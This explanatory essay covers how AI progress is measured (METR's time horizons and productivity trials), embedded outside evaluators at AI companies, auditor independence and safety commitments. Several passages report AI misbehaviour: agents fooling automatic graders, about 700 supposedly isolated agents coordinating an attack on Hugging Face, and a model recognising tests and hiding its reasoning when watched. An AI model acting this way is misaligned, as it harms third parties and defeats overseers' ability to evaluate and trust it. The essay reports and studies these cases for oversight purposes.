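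The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% told METR they had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her 25% of her time overall. If she holds back from the study three of the five tasks where AI helps, METR would measure a saving of only 14% on the remaining seven.

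METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more people away. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The developers' reluctance to give up AI doesn't prove that it sped them up, since the participants in the first trial had also thought AI was saving them time.

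People soon quoted the follow-up as proof of an 18% speed-up. Bowley (2026) tried to correct this misreading in *METR's developer productivity research*. People can now cite METR figures of almost the same size to argue either that AI helps programmers or that it hinders them. The slowdown comes from 16 experienced developers using the tools of early 2025, and METR does not trust the 18% speed-up.

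METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and a return to assigning fixed tasks. It could also ask each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop people from choosing their tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's famous graph shows what AI can do alone. A model's 50% *time horizon* is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

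METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. It can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

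Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *k* is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has an *h* of two hours and a *k* of 0.86. It has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 minutes, so its 80% time horizon is 24 minutes. Its chance of success falls to 50% at two hours and 23% at eight hours.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

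Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The table uses later figures from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, for the first four models and from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* for Mythos. The last row comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information.

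| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Measured by May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported November 2026 | About a work week |

Faisal gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months.

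### Too few long tasks

The recent values are much less certain than the table suggests. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its ability ends. Lee reports that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR labels any value above 16 hours unreliable.

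METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but by February METR (2026) called the new set "nearly saturated". Long tasks are also expensive to time. People had completed only five of the 31 long tasks in the new set, so METR relied on estimates for the others. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR (2026) reported in January that changing the set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

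In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated its estimates for recent models by up to about a fifth. The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noisy data too closely. METR announced the correction on the same page as the graph.

Cheating is harder to correct for. Suppose an agent tries a task six times, solves it honestly twice, fails twice and fools the automatic grader twice. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if cheating counts as success, and 50% if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating. In June 2026 METR got three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider the figures robust. People review suspicious attempts before METR publishes a value, but they can't tell from the data alone what a cheating model could have done honestly.

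Outsiders can test the method because METR publishes its analysis code and data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph. Part of the early rise may have required little improvement in the AI systems.

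On 20 November METR published new results from much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also tested abilities that a computer can't easily grade. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

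### Long tasks and reliable work

Most critics accept that AI is getting better at METR's tasks but doubt that this means much for other tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected in May that a 50% success rate is a low bar when unreliability is the main problem with generative AI. He wrote that nothing in the graph shows that Mythos can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new film and discussing its plot sensibly.

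METR replies that measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. Because the 50% and 80% trends look very similar, METR also expects similar trends at higher success rates. Individual models can depart from this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was initially estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, and the 80% figure was about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

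Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are graded automatically, involve no other agents, and rarely carry serious consequences for mistakes. He also thinks METR timed far too few people, and that they were too close to METR's own circle. METR had itself listed most of these differences from real work, and it has since found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. It says the people it times are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but that they come to each task with little background, like new employees, so someone who knows the project would be faster.

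In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside AI companies to calculate that AI completes 80% of real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projecting METR's measure forward from Epoch AI's index gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR times newcomers, and a specialist can be up to ten times as fast, which may explain part of the gap but would not explain all of it.

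Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest why people can look at the same results and disagree about the trend. The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates. The other two come from drawing METR's curve through those estimates, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
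| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 h 10 min |
| Implied 80% time horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 80% values are rough, because two points aren't enough to check the curve's shape and the values lie far outside the measured range. But on these numbers, someone tracking the 50% horizon sees it more than double in seven months, while someone tracking the 80% horizon sees it hardly change.

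Which side is right depends on how long the agent's work takes to check. If checking is quick, a company can discard every failure and still gain a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, but it can't do this if checking takes a researcher all afternoon. The two sides could make real progress by measuring checking time, which neither time horizon includes.

METR has also tried comparing AI and people by cost. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR first tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made small real improvements, while the apparent gains by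 GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

### Trust without agreement

Even people who want opposite policies now commonly refer to the time horizon. The AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for forecasting very capable AI. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, was written for readers who want faster growth and treated the Mythos result as a sign that AI was becoming more autonomous surprisingly quickly. Richard Hanania thinks AI is a normal technology. When an opponent cited METR to argue that transformative AI is close, Hanania answered with Naam's comparison in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, which moved the argument from whether METR's numbers were right to whether they describe real work.

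Naam rejects the conclusions people draw from the graph, but he calls METR's staff honest and says they are trying to close the gap between their tests and real work. His good opinion of them is probably due in large part to their willingness to publish inconvenient results. The slowdown in the 2025 trial surprised the researchers who ran it. In the other direction, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find AI research accelerating substantially at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, who is on METR's technical staff, made a forecast for the year that was too low.

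Corrections also help, because an organisation that lowers its own published values by up to a fifth gives critics less reason to suspect it of hiding other errors. Open data matter most, because they let someone like Fithian check the work without having to trust METR.

METR's assessment of Anthropic did not come with open data, since METR had given Anthropic the right to redact anything that wasn't public. According to Mother Jones, one sceptic of an intelligence explosion wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed far more concrete evidence, and of better quality.

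## Outside evaluators inside AI companies and thresholds agreed in advance

Outsiders can test an AI model once a company releases it, but the argument about pace increasingly concerns models that hardly anyone outside the company has used. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. Infobae reports that Anthropic put its speed-up at 1.7 times in a document published with its Haiku 5.5 model, while METR estimated 1.9 times because it also had data on unreleased models.

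Test scores also can't show why progress sped up. METR had Anthropic's records on computing power and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the scores, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models, but nobody without the data could tell which analysis was better.

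Companies' own accounts don't solve the problem. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered poor evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The same month, Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, warned that outsiders without deeper access might soon struggle to verify companies' claims about keeping AI under control.

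### The promises of September

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with continuing access inside an AI company. In his September essay, Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman also promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and within days the company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

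The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

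Anthropic had changed its approach considerably by 15 October, when it announced the terms for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can demand redactions in a few narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

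Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers with other projects at Anthropic can't see its work. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will usually try to share it when an assessment requires it.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the top tier of a three-tier system the company is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has put SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing what the company says about biological and chemical weapons, in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

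OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error.
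- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

This work is useful, but the assessors have less access than most employees. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that interviews with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen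 the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cited a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

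Formal access also does little good if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. Balesni wrote that former colleagues "are afraid to speak". OpenAI disputes his account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. When an employee says nothing, an evaluator now has to wonder whether that person is afraid or has nothing to report.

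None of these arrangements produced METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled. According to McCandlish, whose statement ETV Bharat reproduces, that work is separate from the September promises and began well before them. Its heavy redactions therefore don't show how the new terms will work, though those terms still allow redactions. An earlier pilot suggests that how much companies redact depends on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Companies seem readier to let outsiders publish evidence about whether a model misbehaves than evidence about what speeds up research, which is what people arguing about pace most need.

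### Six days inside OpenAI

The review of the attack on Hugging Face shows what outside evaluators can achieve in a short visit. OpenAI let in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. They were supposed to spend two days on site but ended up spending six over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

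With these records they could reconstruct much of what the agents had done. They reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had believed were isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked, which is a little different from trying to steal the answers. Nobody could have learned this by examining Hugging Face's damaged systems.

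They were much less able to check their own interpretation of the material. Three people working eight-hour days for six days have 144 hours between them, or about seven seconds for each message and file, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". More days would have helped with the reading, but researchers also lack good ways to work out what many AI agents are trying to do when they act together, as Greenblatt admitted.

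Outsiders also could not check everything the three had seen, because OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted, as auditors rarely do, that in deciding what to write and redact they had considered that a harsh process might deter companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

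That is a sensible worry, and the evaluators were honest about it. It also means that their need for future access had some influence on the report, which can happen without anyone threatening them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### When auditors stop depending on the company

The best evidence on how auditors behave when they depend on the companies they audit comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire a certified auditor to measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator to see what would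 happen if plants did neither.

They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system. In the other, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

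The usual system was nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. If all the plants that auditors reported really were breaking the limit, so were 52 of every 93 that passed. A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit only from 59% to 56%.

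Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the cuts.

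The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The comparison with AI evaluators is still uncomfortable, even though they differ from those auditors in important ways. Nobody has shown that any AI evaluator falsifies results, and METR would risk its reputation by doing so.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the work |
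|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central pool | Technicians repeat some measurements |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Readers, except where Anthropic redacts |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Still under discussion in the autumn |

METR takes no money from AI companies, so it avoids the conflict of interest that fees create. Accenture, which owns Faculty, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, is less independent. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business. Anthropic has said that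 standards for funding evaluators are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't pick its examiners or decide how long they stay.

AI companies could copy much of the Gujarat scheme without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund, let someone else draw evaluators from an agreed list, and allow a second team to repeat a random part of the first team's analysis inside the company. Such a team could have recalculated METR's figure of 1.9, for example, without any trade secrets leaving the company. People who call METR biased could nominate some of the second team's members.

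Two obstacles would remain. There are few qualified evaluators, so a random draw might often pick the same people. And even a fully independent evaluator can still be wrong, because the science of testing AI is much less developed than that of measuring chimney emissions, where a technician can take a reading with a probe and compare it with a legal limit. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to make sure results meant much outside the settings in which researchers had obtained them.

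### Agreeing on a response before agreeing on the danger

Even if both sides accept what evaluators find, they may still disagree about what to do, and by then each side will know whom the finding favours. An *if-then commitment* is a promise made in advance to take a stated measure if someone observes a stated capability or event. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes the safety policies of AI companies as conditional red lines of this kind.

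A threshold agreed in advance is attractive because people can accept it while disagreeing about how likely the danger is. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 5% chance that within two years AI will be able to bring down a power grid without help, and Ben thinks there is a 60% chance. Someone proposes that companies pause for six months if an evaluator finds this ability. With a perfect test, Ana expects an average delay of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 months, or about nine days, and Ben expects 3.6 months. Both can sign, Ana because she thinks the pause probably won't happen and Ben because he thinks it will probably be needed.

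Real tests make mistakes, which weakens the agreement. Say the test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of safe ones.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a real alarm | 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% |
| Chance of a false alarm | 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% | 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% |
| Chance of a pause | 14% | 58% |
| Share of pauses that would be justified | 32% | 93% |

Ana now expects two out of three pauses to be unnecessary, so she might refuse to sign even though she still agrees that a dangerous model would justify a pause. A better test would persuade her more easily than another argument about the probability.

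The rule also depends on both of them fearing the same thing. Blake and Yael, from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, could hardly have signed such a rule together. The finding that would have alarmed her most would barely have worried him, so he had little reason to accept a pause in response to it.

### Two commitments that came due

Anthropic's policy shows how a company can change a promise before it becomes hard to keep. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI safety level, the next step up in precautions, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it treated Claude Opus 4 as a third-level model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not published the detailed warning signs it had originally promised for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the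 new version included general thresholds.

A larger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer stop if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. In effect, a pause now depended on rivals' progress as well as Anthropic's own safeguards.

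That condition exists because a company that stops alone loses customers and researchers while the dangerous research continues elsewhere. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has had a similar clause, which allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But a promise with this exception won't reassure someone who expects a race, because a race is when the exception would apply.

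*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. In the weakest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In a stronger version, several developers use the same auditor and all agree to pause if any of their models fails. In the strongest, the law requires testing and pausing.

Anthropic still has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy in November and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. An outside evaluator can therefore dispute whether a company has crossed a threshold, but the company still decides.

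OpenAI's case is more encouraging in one respect. Its safety framework has a "Critical" level for models with extreme hacking ability, and the 2025 version called for OpenAI to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August 2026, the company said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It paused work that did not meet stricter controls and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached Critical. Two days later, it began releasing Astra but restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

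OpenAI admitted, against its own interest, that a model had crossed a threshold the company had set, and it slowed down for a few weeks. It then decided for itself that it had done enough. Rodriguez says that the people testing Astra told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe. The model recognised about half of the tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, the test will miss real dangers, and this is the mistake that would worry Ben most.

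In both cases, the company wrote its own threshold, judged whether a model had crossed it, and kept the power to change the consequences. For opponents to trust such a commitment, someone else would need to do at least one of these three things.

### What the public rules require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, lists independent evaluation as one of four measures but doesn't explain how anyone should carry it out. Trump has called the one-page accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the accord. But the accord is so vague that it sets a much lower standard than Altman's own pledge of employee-like access, and OpenAI mentioned only the accord when it announced the programme.

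State governments have been more specific. Illinois has an audit law and California has an auditor registry. A law can stop a company from declining an audit, and a registry can keep out unqualified auditors. But Gujarat already had compulsory audits and certified auditors when its plants were passing inspections they should have failed. The reports there changed because of a package of reforms that stopped plants from choosing and paying their auditors and had someone repeat the measurements. A comparison of the state rules should therefore start with who chooses the auditors, who pays them, and whether anyone repeats their measurements.

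They should also ask who acts on a bad report. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their emissions because a regulator could punish them. In *send them in*, the analyst Anton Leicht argues that the American government needs permanent outside observers at AI companies, with access to staff, executives and internal messages. He thinks many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to train a model, long before there is a product to inspect. Such observers would be harder to dismiss than evaluators invited by the companies. But people who distrust the government would have a new reason to doubt the findings, and an administration that opposes a slowdown might choose observers who ask few questions.

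In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a new body to set standards for the whole industry. Infostart, a Hungarian news site, reports that the body would set rules for how companies must contain their systems and keep a public register of serious safety incidents. The signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient and want companies to isolate models from outside networks at first and put them under independent supervision. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said the European Union's AI Act was already suited to dealing with the risks of uncontrolled AI.

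LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks the recent incidents point mainly to engineering mistakes and not to an existential risk from AI. This objection applies more to the scientists' diagnosis than to the body they propose. If companies keep making engineering mistakes that let their agents attack strangers, containment standards and a public list of failures would be an ordinary response, similar to airlines reporting near misses, and people could support them without believing that AI poses an existential risk.

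A register could also help test his claim. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A panel chosen by LeCun and the signatories could agree, before reading the records, on how to distinguish a badly configured test from an agent that knowingly worked around a barrier. The panel could then sort the incidents and publish how many fall into each category.

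## International scientific panels and citizens' assemblies

Nobody has yet asked such a panel to sort AI incidents, but two international bodies already tell governments what scientists know about AI and where they disagree. Neither has a mandate to recommend policy, so somebody else has to decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit. Some political theorists would give that job to a *citizens' assembly*, a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery who hear evidence, discuss it and vote.

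### Two panels on AI

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a series of reports on the capabilities and risks of AI. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The independent experts who wrote the report, led by Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over its content, so governments could not veto the text.

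The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* summarises the rules for the first edition, which require the report to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The writers try to reach a consensus, and if they fail, the report can note dissenting views.

The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Secretary-General picked 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly then appointed them in a recorded vote requested by the United States, according to Lokmat Times' *UN Chief says newly appointed AI panel to provide insights*. The members come from countries as hostile to each other as Iran and Israel, but they serve in a personal capacity until February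 2029.

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. Its main warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also warns that governments that wait for conclusive evidence may get it too late to use it.

Bengio chairs the first body and co-chairs the second. He also argued in the 2023 Toronto debate that AI research poses an existential threat, and joined the scientists who called in October for a new body to set standards. A reader who distrusts Bengio therefore has a reason to distrust both reports, though none of this makes either one wrong. Agreement between the two reports should also count for less than agreement between two bodies with nobody in common.

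### Four paths to 2030

Experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, so the 2026 safety report lists the possibilities. It says progress "could plateau near current capability levels, slow, remain steady, or accelerate dramatically", as quoted in Computer Weekly. It adds that huge investments suggest developers expect further gains, while shortages of energy, data or chips could slow progress.

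LeCun, Amodei, Kokotajlo and Narayanan could all agree with that sentence. It will also be true whatever happens, because it covers every possible direction without assigning probabilities. When METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, nobody could say whether the report had been right or wrong.

The writers had good reasons for caution, since a report that predicted a single path would have misrepresented the field and might have lost contributors. But they could have been more informative without hiding the disagreement. Suppose a quarter of the contributors put the chance of a dramatic acceleration by 2030 below 10% and another quarter put it above 50%. Printing those two figures, with a definition of "dramatic", would show a minister how widely the contributors disagree and let readers score the forecasts later.

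The UN Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticizes the panel's report for playing down the disagreement and noting only that "no member endorses every point". A reader can't tell whether one member doubted a minor detail or half of them doubted the main warning.

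The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested another design before the UN set up the panel, in which a political council would review each report and could add dissenting opinions in footnotes. However, a footnote can make one member's dissent look widely shared. Printing the number of members who agree with each main finding would avoid that.

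### What the climate panel achieved

The UN panel aims to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, does for global warming, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). The IPCC has published six major assessments since 1990. Governments and other organisations nominate its authors, who are volunteers and must answer comments from outside experts and governments. For the 2021 report on climate science, 234 authors answered more than 78,000.

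Government delegates then go through the summary line by line with the authors. Every government has to accept the wording, and the authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report. This makes the summary hard for any government to disown afterwards, but it also lets governments remove whatever embarrasses them. In 2014 they cut charts of emissions by country income group from one summary, although the charts stayed in the full report. The delegates were arguing about who would have to pay, and the charts might have influenced that argument.

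The IPCC's temperature forecasts have held up fairly well. In 1990 it projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions kept growing as usual, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5. The world has since warmed by roughly 0.2°C a decade. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 temperature projections from 1970 to 2007, including the IPCC's. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did after they corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions. The IPCC's sea-level projections were too low. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues reported in 2012 that the sea was rising about 60% faster than its central projection.

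The IPCC projects how much the world will warm if emissions follow a certain path, so readers can check the science separately from the assumptions about what people will do. An AI panel could likewise forecast AI systems' test scores for a given growth in computing power. If companies then bought less computing power than the forecast assumed, the forecast would not count as a failure. However, climate forecasters can rely on well-understood physics, and AI research has no equivalent.

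It is much harder to show that the IPCC narrowed political disagreement. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American Democrats who call climate change a major threat to their country rose from 58% to 78% in the decade to 2022, while the share of Republicans stayed at about 23%. The gap grew from about 35 points to 55 in a period when the IPCC completed an entire assessment. It might have grown even more without the IPCC, but there is no way to test this.

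The IPCC probably had more influence on diplomats, who used its reports in negotiating the 2015 Paris Agreement. Even that influence depends on who holds office. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC, although American delegates had approved its summaries for decades.

### Speed, governments and conflicts of interest

An annual report can be out of date by the time it is published. The UN panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face became public. The panel has partly addressed this problem by also publishing short briefs on urgent subjects. In the first, published in September, the panel discussed the attack and found that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

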